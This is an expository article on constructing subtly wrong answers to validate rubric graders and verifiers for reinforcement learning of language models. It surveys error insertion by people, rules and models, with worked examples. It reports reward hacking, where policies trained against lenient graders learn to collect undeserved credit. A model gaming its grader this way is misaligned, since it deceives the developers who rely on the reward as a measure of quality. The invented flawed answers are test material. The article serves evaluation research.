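# Constructing realistic, subtly wrong answers to test AI graders

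## What a grader validation suite measures

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a key or running the code against tests. Medical advice and essays on contract law can't be scored this way, so developers can use a rubric grader, a second language model that scores each answer against a written list of criteria.

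Rubric graders make mistakes, and a policy trained on their scores learns from those mistakes. Before training starts, developers can run the grader on a validation suite, a fixed set of answers whose quality they already know. Some of these answers have to be wrong in ways that a competent reader might miss. People can write them, a program or a language model can insert errors into good answers, or developers can collect errors that the policy itself makes. The choice affects the cost, how much control developers have over the errors, and how well the grader's results on the suite predict its behaviour in training.

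### How a score becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early statement of the method, treats exact answer checking as a rubric with a single criterion. Longer rubrics give each criterion a weight, and some criteria describe faults, with negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this formula for the reward:

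$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. An answer earns the weight of each merit the grader finds and each fault it does not find. The result lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a grader scores answers to the question "Why does pasta take longer to cook on a high mountain?" The rubric gives one point each for saying that air pressure is lower, that water boils below 100 °C, and that cooler water cooks more slowly. A fourth criterion, "makes a false statement about the physics", has weight −3.

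| Answer | Text | Reward if the grader catches the flame error | Reward if it misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Air pressure is lower, so water boils below 100 °C, and cooler water cooks pasta more slowly. A stronger flame will not help, because boiling water gets no hotter. | 1 | 1 |
| Obviously wrong | Air pressure is higher, so water boils above 100 °C and the heat toughens the pasta. | 0 | 0 |
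| Subtly wrong | Air pressure is lower, so water boils below 100 °C, and cooler water cooks pasta more slowly. A stronger flame will help, because it makes the boiling water hotter. | 0.5 | 1 |

The subtly wrong answer contains everything the rubric asks for, so it can lose points only on the general criterion about false statements. To apply that criterion, the grader has to know the physics.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the answers to one question with each other. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Answers above the mean become more likely, and answers below it less likely. Suppose the policy writes two sound answers and one of each wrong kind. With the careful grader the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.625, and training discourages the flame error. With the other grader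 they are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is now 0.75, and training encourages the flame error exactly as strongly as it encourages the truth. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, put the general point briefly: GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. ("Verifier" is the usual name for any procedure that checks answers, whether a program or a model.)

Mahmoud and colleagues observed this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they asked three stronger models whether the trained model deserved the credit it had just begun to receive on individual criteria. All three rejected 39% of the new credit at the start and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

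Some errors that a grader accepts do not spread to other questions. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient grader rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. Lenient grading still did harm, because the model never learned to abstain. One model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

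### Detection, false alarms and clean controls

The detection rate is the share of flawed answers that the grader marks as flawed. The false alarm rate is the share of sound answers that it marks as flawed. Research on verifiers uses other names, which are easy to misread because "positive" means that the verifier accepts the answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), for example, defines the false-positive rate as accepted wrong answers divided by all wrong answers. The detection rate is therefore 100% minus the false-positive rate, and the false alarm rate is the false-negative rate.

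When a grader gives a rubric score, someone must also decide what counts as marking an answer as flawed. One solution is to compare the flawed answer's score with the original's. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single medical errors into model answers and checked whether the original scored higher than the altered copy. The most common result on each of the three medical benchmarks was a tie.

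A detection rate means little alone, since a grader that rejects everything detects every error. Each flawed variant (a sound answer changed so that it contains a known error) therefore needs a clean control, a matching sound answer that the grader should accept. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) had six language models judge 193 correct runs of a clinical task in a simulated health record system and 416 copies of those runs with one clinical error each. When the models saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and flagged the faulty ones no more often. If they had been tested only on faulty runs, they would have seemed to catch about half the errors, even though they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Given the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital system's replies, they flagged only about 6% of the correct runs,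 and their detection rate exceeded their false alarm rate by 75 percentage points.

That difference, detection rate minus false alarm rate, has several names. Ghafouri calls it paired discrimination. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi call it Youden's index, J, and say that it scales the learning signal in training if a verifier's errors are random. The policy learns nothing when J is zero and learns the wrong thing when J is negative. J understates the harm from errors that the policy can learn to trigger, because those errors become more frequent during training.

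The best controls differ from the flawed answer only in the error. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites a technical standard that a later one has replaced. As a control, they used the same question and answer but set the date before the replacement, when the citation was still correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on flawed answers.

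Rejecting correct answers also does harm in training, and the damage can spread further than the damage from accepting a wrong answer. One of the graders that Yue and Vance used rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training on 750 questions, the policy said "I don't know" to 98% of the unseen questions about former-state capitals that it had known before training. A suite whose clean controls are all of one easy kind can therefore miss a serious fault in the grader.

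### How often graders accept wrong answers

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies of verifier error published up to September 2026. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its detection rate, the share of wrong answers it rejected, was therefore 66.4%. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers on the same set and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that model-based verifiers tend towards accepting answers. One exception is a mathematical reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, so the 2.0% may understate how often the model would accept realistic ones.

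Rubric graders also tend to be too lenient. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority verdict of three frontier models, criterion by criterion. On medical rubrics, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of judgements and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%; on science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. GPT-5 did much better on the medical rubrics, at 4.4% and 3.0%. The wrong-credit percentages are shares of all judgements, so they understate how often an unmet criterion passes. If half the criteria were unmet, a rate of 10.3% would mean that 20.6% of the unmet criteria passed. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found the same leniency in Gemini 3 Flash, whose scores for chatbot conversations were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

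Graders do much worse on hard cases. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected criteria on which good judges disagreed and tested twelve models on the hardest of them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound cases accepted, ranged from about 56% to 85%, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are low because the cases were chosen to be hard, so they do not represent ordinary grading, but they show how graders perform where a policy has the most to gain from their mistakes.

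Nearly all such rates are measured on a fixed set of answers, but a policy changes during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the detection rate of a verifier without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. That study involved no reinforcement learning, so it only suggests what may happen in training.

### Where wrong answers come from

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, reviewed benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent statements that the evidence does not support. They sorted the benchmarks by provenance, meaning how the error got into the answer. The scheme works just as well for other kinds of error.

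Natural errors arise when a model tries to do the intended task and fails. Annotators find these errors afterwards, and nobody chooses them in advance. They resemble the mistakes models make in real use, but their number and kind are hard to control and vary from model to model.

Semi-natural errors are also genuine model mistakes, but the conditions were chosen to make them likely. The benchmark PsiloQA, for instance, withholds the text a model needs to answer, and HaluEval-Wild picks real user questions that tend to cause failures. Such data over-represents whatever kind of failure the conditions provoke.

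The builder of a synthetic benchmark creates the errors directly. FAVA-Bench, for example, inserts factual errors into text. This lets the builder include equal numbers of every type of error, but the errors may carry traces of the procedure that made them.

Errors are synthetic, or "inserted", if people write them or if programs or language models insert them. Errors in the policy's own outputs are natural if the policy was simply answering, and semi-natural, or "elicited", if the developers deliberately provoked them. For training, it also matters whether an error is on-policy, which means that the current version of the policy made it. A natural error by another model is not on-policy.

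Pan and colleagues chose natural failures for their benchmark, arguing that artificial ones may not generalise to real settings. Farrow and colleagues acknowledged that inserted errors are less representative, but used them because inserting one error and leaving the rest of the answer alone isolates its effect. Both arguments are reasonable, and several studies have measured how large the gap between natural and inserted errors is in practice.

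### Subtlety, severity and realism

Suite builders often say that they want "realistic, subtle, serious" errors, as if the three went together. They are separate properties.

Subtlety is how hard an error is to notice, measured by how often specified graders or people miss it. It varies by grader. Of nine tenfold medication overdoses in Ghafouri's suite, the medically trained model MedGemma missed four, and the other five judges missed none. Subtlety also depends on what the grader can see. A judge that reads only the final answer cannot tell that a laboratory test was skipped. A count of misses can also include errors that the grader noticed. In nine of 40 wrongly favourable verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the grader acknowledged the contradiction in its explanation and passed the run anyway.

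Severity is how much an error harms the answer's correctness or use. Clinicians who reviewed the errors in Farrow and colleagues' study agreed strongly that wrong doses and wrong treatment thresholds could change a patient's diagnosis or care, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. In one example, changing a dose a hundredfold did not change the score. By contrast, most reviewers thought needless advice to seek emergency care was unlikely to harm anyone, but the grader caught 86.4% of instances once a rubric named it as an error.

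Existing labels tend to record either how subtle an error is or how serious it is, but not both. Belikova and Rykov point to RAGTruth, which separates "evident" from "subtle" conflicts with a source, and to WikiBio-GPT3, which separates minor from major inaccuracies. A suite needs both labels because neither can replace the other.

Realism is how closely an error resembles the ones a particular policy makes at a particular time. The claim about the flame might be subtle, but if the policy always gets that point right, seeing the grader catch it won't help developers judge the rewards they are about to give.

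### Why the mix of errors matters

Graders find some types of error much easier than others, so the overall detection rate depends on how many of each type the suite contains:

$$D = \sum_k p_k d_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of errors that belong to type $k$, and $d_k$ is the detection rate on that type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader detects 95% of wrong figures, 70% of omitted conditions (a rule stated without its exception, say) and 40% of unsupported inferences. Wrong figures are easy to insert, so the suite has 60% of those, 30% omitted conditions and 10% unsupported inferences:

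0.60 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.10 × 40% = 82%

Now suppose that the policy rarely gets a figure wrong. Its errors are 20% wrong figures, 40% omitted conditions and 40% unsupported inferences:

0.20 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% + 0.40 × 40% = 63%

The grader catches the same share of each error type as before, but it now misses 37 errors in 100 instead of 18 because the mix of errors has changed. Training can shift the mix further in this direction, since it discourages the errors that the grader catches.

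The real differences between error types are about as large. Given the full record, Ghafouri's judges detected 99% of swapped units and 49% of misreported clinical values. Their overall rate of 84% is an average over eight error types, weighted by the number of cases. Six of the types have exactly 60 cases each because of the study's design, so those counts don't reflect how often clinical agents make those mistakes. If half the errors were misreported values and the other types kept their relative proportions, the same judges would detect about 70% of errors.

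A developer who knows the policy's mix of error types can correct for this by reporting the detection rate for each type and reweighting. The correction assumes that inserted errors are as hard to detect as natural errors of the same type. If inserted errors are easier to detect, every $d_k$ is too high and reweighting can't fix it. Reweighting also can't account for a type of error that the policy makes but the suite omits, because there is no detection rate for that type.

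## Studies in which people write the errors

The most direct way to get a flawed variant is to pay someone who knows the subject to insert an error into a good answer. The writer knows where the error is and can explain it, and the rest of the answer stays the same. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used this method at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a model that reads a question and an answer containing code, then comments on the faults it finds. It gives no score, but it has to notice the same things as a rubric grader. The models, from the GPT-4 family, are now old, but the study is still worth knowing in detail because the team tested their critics on both inserted errors and naturally occurring ones.

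### How OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs

The team started from ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python code. Contractors edited the code to introduce subtle bugs, which the team called tampering, and then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also had access to a model critic, and the team asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This standard was loose, because a critic that usually catches a bug will still miss it now and then, and the team did not enforce it strictly. Even so, the bugs became noticeably harder for both critics and the researchers to find. The team replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so the contractors wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

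The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the edited code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor could do this because they knew the bug. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell whether an obscure complaint about a program is right, or whether a critique has missed something serious. Compared with independent raters, contractors tended to overrate critiques made from their own descriptions, which is a reason to have someone other than the author judge an inserted error.

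ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs held out for testing than other contractors who reviewed the same code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how short the human reviews were, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge (of particular libraries, for example), and only then to the difficulty of the bugs. The models also reported more trivial or imaginary problems than people did, and the models that reported more imaginary bugs tended to catch more real ones.

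### Inserted bugs compared with bugs that people had caught

The team's other test set consisted of programming answers with natural errors. During ChatGPT's ordinary training, a rater had given each answer a low score and pointed out a clear fault. The inserted bugs were more severe on average than these natural errors and harder for people to catch, whereas the usual worry is that inserted errors are too easy.

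Much of the difference could come from how the team chose the two sets. A person had already caught every natural bug in the collection, so each was by definition catchable, whereas contractors had tried to make the inserted bugs slip past a critic. Suppose that $p_k$ is the share of a policy's errors that are of kind $k$, and $c_k$ is the chance that a human rater catches one. The share of kind $k$ among the caught errors is then

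$$q_k = \frac{p_k c_k}{\sum_j p_j c_j}$$

Suppose a policy makes 60 plain errors and 40 obscure ones, and raters catch 90% of the plain errors and 10% of the obscure ones. The raters will have caught 54 plain errors and 4 obscure ones. A grader that detects 95% of plain errors and 40% of obscure ones will detect 91% of the errors the raters caught, 73% of all 100 errors, and 48% of the 42 errors the raters missed. After the policy is trained on the raters' scores, its remaining errors will look more like the 42 they missed.

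The comparison therefore can't settle whether inserted bugs are harder or easier than natural bugs in general, which later studies address more directly. It does show that how natural errors are collected matters. A developer who builds a suite from complaints, low ratings or bug reports gets natural errors, but mostly easy ones.

Inserted bugs made critiques easier to rate consistently. When two contractors compared critiques of low-rated answers drawn at random from the training data, they often disagreed about which critique was better. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and they had a description of it, and most often on whether a critique had mentioned the known bug. The description probably explains most of the improvement. If so, a well-described natural error should help raters too. The team also trained critics without any tampered code. In an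 automated evaluation that used GPT-4 in place of the human raters, these critics did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The team suspected that inconsistent human ratings had produced a poor reward model.

Hand-edited code might also contain signs of the editing. To check, the team trained classifiers to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, which makes an obvious sign unlikely. Larger models did steadily better, but they could have done so either by learning an editor's habits or by understanding the bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54% of the bugs, so they weren't simply relying on the same cues as the classifier.

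Most of CriticGPT's training data came from tampering, and this affected which errors it reported. The version trained by reinforcement learning alone had a bigger advantage over ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. On the natural set, its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. The team attributed this to its greater caution and smaller training budget. They compensated with a search procedure that sampled 28 critiques for each answer and favoured those with high predicted ratings and more comments. With that procedure, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time.

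### Natural errors that people had missed

Two smaller experiments in the same study dealt with natural errors that people do not easily catch. In one, the team ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first rater had called flawless. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication, second raters without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

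These percentages can't be compared directly, because the 24% is a share of the answers that the critic flagged and the 6% is a share of all the "flawless" answers that a second person rated. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would come to 6% of the total, no more than the unaided raters found. The critique may also have swayed some reviewers. The experiment does show that data approved by a human rater can contain hundreds of serious natural errors, and that a critic can help people find them.

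The other experiment used programming-contest problems with test suites that could settle which solutions were right. The team sampled ChatGPT's solutions repeatedly until they had pairs, one passing and one failing, for problems hard enough to challenge people. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The critic was an early version and wrote only one critique per solution. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the critiques did not help because they had spent far more computation on finding the solutions than on criticising them.

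Reinforcement learning has a similar imbalance, since a policy makes a great many attempts and the grader typically judges each one once. The study's heavily sampled failures, which no contractor wrote, are probably the closest of all its errors to what a grader will have to judge late in training.

### Error sets written by experts

The wrong options in multiple-choice medical exams are ready-made mistakes. For one part of *MEDEC*, a collection of clinical notes (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), four annotators with medical backgrounds wrote a wrong option into the patient's story. For the other part, four medical students altered 244 real notes from three hospital systems in Washington state. They replaced a diagnosis, drug or other item with a similar but distinct one, sometimes with suggestions from software, and justified each change in writing. Each replacement had to contradict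 at least two other parts of the note. This rule excludes debatable errors, as well as mistakes that the rest of the note does not expose, such as the wrong dose of a drug mentioned only once.

Two doctors who read 569 of the test notes correctly classified 80% and 72% of them as flawed or sound. On the full test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 70% right and OpenAI's o1-preview 67%. The two models had similar scores but made very different mistakes. Judging from the published counts, o1-preview detected about 95% of the errors but also flagged about 62% of the sound notes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected about 63% of the errors and flagged about 22% of the sound notes.

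Some of the doctors' "mistakes" look more like disagreements with the exam, because the second-best option in an exam is not always an error in a patient's record. In one note, a woman has heartburn and mild anaemia, and the supposed error is that her doctor ordered a test for blood in the stool instead of referring her for an endoscopy. One of the two doctors who checked the note found nothing wrong with it, and the other objected to something else.

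*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to ten error types in English, Chinese and Arabic. Language models helped turn the exam questions into notes, and clinicians contributed real cases for error types the exams lacked. Two clinicians then reviewed every item. In English, 7.5% of the test items had wrong labels, mostly confusions between neighbouring error types. One clinician found problems in 5% of the Chinese items and the other in 6.5%. About 12% of the Arabic items had problems, including outdated procedures.

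In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* (Salam, Stüwe and colleagues, 2025), a trainee radiologist wrote up to seven errors into each of 100 reports, aiming for realistic clinical scenarios. Senior radiologists decided by consensus which errors to keep, leaving 397. Four models detected an average of 88% of the numerical errors and 70% of the errors of interpretation. In 80 readings of error-free reports, the models raised one false alarm.

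Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, made four altered copies of each of 256 reports, with one error per copy. A radiologist and a trainee wrote the errors, and two other radiologists checked that each was a plausible mistake with possible clinical consequences. GPT-4.1 flagged 72% to 85% of unsuitable recommendations, depending on the type of scan, but only 34% to 48% of physically impossible statements. One of these described "metal calcifications" in the brain, which any radiologist would spot at once. The people who write errors therefore can't be the only judges of how subtle they are. It also seems unlikely that many people or models would write "metal calcifications" in earnest. The team tested the models only on altered reports, so it did not measure a false alarm rate.

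*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested models on matched pairs of correct and flawed notes. The models often cited the relevant text but still gave both versions the same verdict. The public paired sets in the study contain only substitutions, in which a wrong item replaces a right one. A grader's results on these sets are therefore weak evidence of how well it catches omissions, such as a missing warning or exception.

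For its science questions, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A version of GPT-4 drafted arguments for wrong answers, and 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates, tried to make the flaws subtler. They were asked for errors that would fool a non-expert even with a calculator and an internet search. Each solution also had to have a clear first error, so that other experts would ideally agree on where the reasoning went wrong. The experts revised 165 drafts and accepted 33 unchanged.

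OpenAI's o3-mini marked 96% of these flawed solutions as flawed, but it also rejected 45% of the sound ones. It identified the same error as the expert in only 62% of the flawed solutions. Every flawed solution ended in a wrong option, so a model that could answer the question itself could reject the solution without finding the flaw. A suite meant to test whether a grader reads the reasoning needs some items with a right answer and a bad argument.

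Legal researchers have used other methods. For another part of *FindTheFlaws*, six American attorneys annotated errors in 40 model-written arguments about contract and evidence law. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used an automated pipeline to produce more than 7,500 flawed contracts, a number lawyers could hardly match by hand.

### Skill and cost

Writing an error avoids the work of searching for one, which can be slow and unreliable. The clinicians who evaluated GPT-4's answers to hard exam questions for Recchia and colleagues spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians reached the official answer, so the team set those questions aside as unreliable. The attorneys agreed on roughly 80% of the sentences in the legal arguments. Classifying 333 natural bugs for *Bugs in Large Language Models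 Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) took about 108 person-hours, or 19 minutes per bug, even though tests had already shown that the programs were faulty.

Someone who inserts an error already knows the answer to the question that took those annotators so long. But inventing a convincing error takes skill. The science experts changed the answer options of 19 questions, most often because they couldn't construct a good deceptive argument for any of the existing wrong options. Reviewers then have to check the result. In the medical sets, they were often more senior than the people who wrote the errors.

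Hand-written sets tend to be small because they are expensive to produce. In an experiment by Liu and Shah, described in the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), models found the deliberate error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. With so few papers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%. A suite used in training also has a running cost, because experts have to write new errors as the policy stops making the old ones.

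### Whether people write the errors that models make

The error types in several expert-written sets came from human sources. Ben Abacha and colleagues chose theirs after analysing which questions appear most often in medical board exams. Salam and colleagues used common faults of radiology reports, including transposed letters and words that dictation software might mishear. Those are sensible choices for checking doctors' reports. A language model seldom transposes letters and has no dictation software, so the same errors would be a poor test for a grader of model answers.

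Studies of programming compare human and model errors more directly. Tambon and colleagues examined bugs that three early code models had made on functions from real software projects. Some bugs, such as a misread requirement or a forgotten special case, could have come from a human programmer. Others were less human, such as calls to functions that did not exist or steps that nobody had requested. For instance, OpenAI's Codex was asked to return a program's option flags as a string, but it sorted them first, which made the result wrong. An earlier study by Fan and colleagues found that Codex's bugs in contest problems needed much the same repairs as human bugs. Tambon and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks, since contest problems are simpler and come with fuller descriptions. Newer models probably have different error patterns, but the disagreement between the studies suggests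 that people can imitate a model's errors better on some tasks than on others.

In mathematics, people and models also failed differently. According to *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), human contestants in the USA Mathematical Olympiad most often fail by not finding a solution, and they usually know it. The models tested in early 2025 almost always claimed success, but their proofs often rested on unjustified steps, and o3-mini frequently dismissed crucial steps as trivial. To reproduce this failure, a mathematician would have to replace a necessary argument with a confident sentence, because changing a sign or misapplying a theorem produces a different kind of error.

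Editing a model's own answer, as OpenAI's contractors did, keeps the style and most of the content realistic. But the editor still chooses the error, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that the inserted bugs were distributed quite differently from natural ones. They proposed training models to insert the bugs instead, hoping the results would be closer to what an assistant normally writes.

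## Studies in which programs or language models insert the errors

Programs and language models can insert errors much faster than people can. Programmers have tested their software tests in a similar way for decades. They make small deliberate changes to a working program and count how many the tests catch. *RubricCraft* (2026) traces this method, called mutation testing, to a 1978 paper by DeMillo and colleagues, and describes a rubric as a software test written in ordinary language. It also cites a 2014 study by Just and colleagues, in which tests that caught more inserted faults tended to catch more real ones. Ghafouri also borrowed the idea from software when putting clinical errors into correct runs.

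### Why developers insert errors

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that natural hallucinations are fairly rare, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to annotate. To build their benchmark, HaluCheck, they had language models alter chosen phrases in encyclopedia passages, answers to factual questions and records of AI agents at work. It contains about 42,000 pairs of sound and altered items in English and Chinese. Because they knew each altered phrase and what it had replaced, they could also test whether a model could find and correct the error in a passage. Almost all of the fourteen models they tried did much worse at this than at saying whether the passage contained an error.

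*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) evaluates a grader that checks language models' reasoning about security holes in software. Nobody had labelled natural errors in such reasoning, so the researchers inserted known errors into valid examples.

Inserted errors can also include dangerous ones that a policy seldom makes. One answer that Farrow and colleagues altered recommends aspirin instead of acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection. In children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness. A grader ought to catch that mistake, but a developer might have to read a huge number of the policy's answers to find an example.

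Inserting errors lets the builder of a test set choose how many of each type to include. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses 2,092 items with one inserted error each, 523 for each of four types, so it can measure the detection rate for each type with about equal precision. A collection of naturally occurring errors might have only a handful of examples of the rarest type. The overall detection rate still needs to be reweighted to match how often the policy makes each type of error.

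In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) studied which of six ways of laying out a model's reasoning best helped people spot mistakes. They needed comparable errors in all six versions of a solution, which a model can't be relied on to make naturally. So they took problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, put errors into some of the solutions, and checked by hand that each of the 42 flawed solutions had exactly one error.

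A pipeline can also produce new items when the old ones stop being useful, for example because newer models have seen them in training. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into recent conference papers. They could repeat the process with later papers, though they warn that it takes a lot of computing.

### The usual procedure

Most pipelines follow roughly the same steps. In an invented example, the question is "Why wasn't 1900 a leap year?" and the rubric gives one point each for saying that the year is slightly shorter than 365¼ days, giving the correct rule about years that end in 00, and applying that rule to 1900.

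1. Choose an answer that someone has checked and found sound: "The seasons repeat every 365.2422 days, slightly less than 365¼, so a leap day every four years is a little too much. The Gregorian calendar corrects for this by skipping the leap day in years that end in 00, unless they divide evenly by 400. So 1900 had no 29 February, although 2000 did." The check matters even for an answer as simple as this. A draft saying that the Earth takes slightly less than 365¼ days to go round the Sun would be wrong, because the full orbit takes slightly more.
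2. Pick an error type that suits the answer. This one states a rule with an exception, so "omitted condition" will work.
3. Make the edit. The calendar now skips the leap day "in every year that ends in 00".
4. Record where the error is, what the correct text was, why the new text is wrong and what score the answer should now get. Here the second criterion fails, so the right score is two out of three.
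5. Carry the change through the rest of the answer. The last sentence still mentions 29 February 2000, which contradicts the new rule. Change it to "So 1900 had no 29 February, and 2100 won't have one either." That sentence is true, so the clean control can use it too, and the two versions then differ only in the rule.
6. Have a second checker, either a person or another model, confirm that the new rule is false, that nothing else has gone wrong and that the answer still reads naturally.
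7. Discard the item if it fails, or try once more.

An item can test the grader only if the rubric covers the error. If the second criterion asked only whether the answer mentions a special rule for years that end in 00, even a perfect grader would give the flawed variant full marks, and the rubric would be at fault. Farrow and colleagues wanted to find such gaps, so they inserted errors without looking at the criteria. A developer who wants to test the grader should instead aim each error at a stated criterion.

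Farrow and colleagues did not confirm that their starting answers, which came from OpenAI's o3, were free of errors. When they later ran an automated fact-checker on some of the pairs, it flagged claims in 55.3% of the originals as unsupported, and nobody established how many of those claims were wrong. The pairs can still show whether one added error lowers a score. But an original that may contain errors is a poor control, because a grader that flags an error in it might be right.

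Pipelines differ most in how they choose the error. Farrow and colleagues asked two models which of 13 error types suited each answer, and inserted an error only where both agreed. Qiu and colleagues first measured where language models hallucinate, found high rates for numbers and dates, and chose their error types to match. Xi and colleagues avoided a fixed list because they thought it would miss some kinds of error and produce others that had little to do with a paper's argument. They had a model list each paper's main claims and then write one error to undermine each claim.

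Language models are unreliable at giving the position of a passage in a long text, so Xi and colleagues asked for an exact copy of the original passage along with the altered one. To locate each edit, a program searched the paper for the copy and accepted a match that was at least 90% similar. A fresh run of the model then listed every other passage that the error affected, so that a grader could get credit for pointing to any of them.

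For the final check, Farrow and colleagues used a program to confirm that the two versions differed only in the declared changes. A language model then judged whether the intended error was present, whether it could plausibly affect a patient's diagnosis or care, and whether the text was still fluent. If an item failed, the model that had inserted the error got one more try with the checker's comments.

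### Edits made by a rule

A program can make some edits without a language model. It can swap a number, reverse an inequality, delete a sentence or cut a clause that begins with "unless".

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, used only rules of this kind. They were testing a published measure of mathematical ability that counts a solution only if its final answer is right and a language model approves the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to competition and exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. The first copy had a single wrong number in the middle of the working. The second was missing the last quarter of its reasoning. In the third, only the final answer was wrong, and in the fourth, the same wrong value replaced the right one wherever it appeared. The wrong numbers resembled the right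 ones. For example, some differed by one or two, and others had two digits swapped.

| Share of solutions accepted | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One wrong number in the working | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong final answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Inserting a wrong number in the working had no measurable effect on any judge's verdicts. Cutting the end of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, even though the cut was visible in the text. The two larger judges rejected most solutions with a wrong final answer, but accepted more of them when the working agreed with that answer. R1-distill, the small model originally specified for the measure, accepted most wrong answers whether or not the working agreed with them.

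Taşaltı and colleagues used rules to insert the errors so that they did not have to trust a second model to do it and anyone could reproduce the altered copies exactly. They acknowledge that this makes the errors less realistic. They didn't check whether each changed number mattered to the steps that followed, so some of the errors in the working may have been harmless. Find-and-replace also doesn't redo the arithmetic. If it turns 12 × 7 = 84 into 12 × 7 = 85, the working supports the wrong answer, but through a mistake that a capable model would seldom make.

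Rules work best on text with a predictable form, such as numbers, units, dates and code. In the leap-year answer, a program could easily cut the clause about dividing by 400, but it would not make the necessary change to the sentence about 2000. It also could not write a legal argument that relies on a case decided under a different statute, because making that mistake convincingly requires knowing the law.

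### Edits made by a language model

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly, using mathematical statements translated from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A translation can be valid Lean and still mean something different from the original. In one example, the original concerns the product of two functions, but the Lean version uses their sum. Other errors depend on quirks of Lean, such as its rule that 3 − 5 = 0 for natural numbers.

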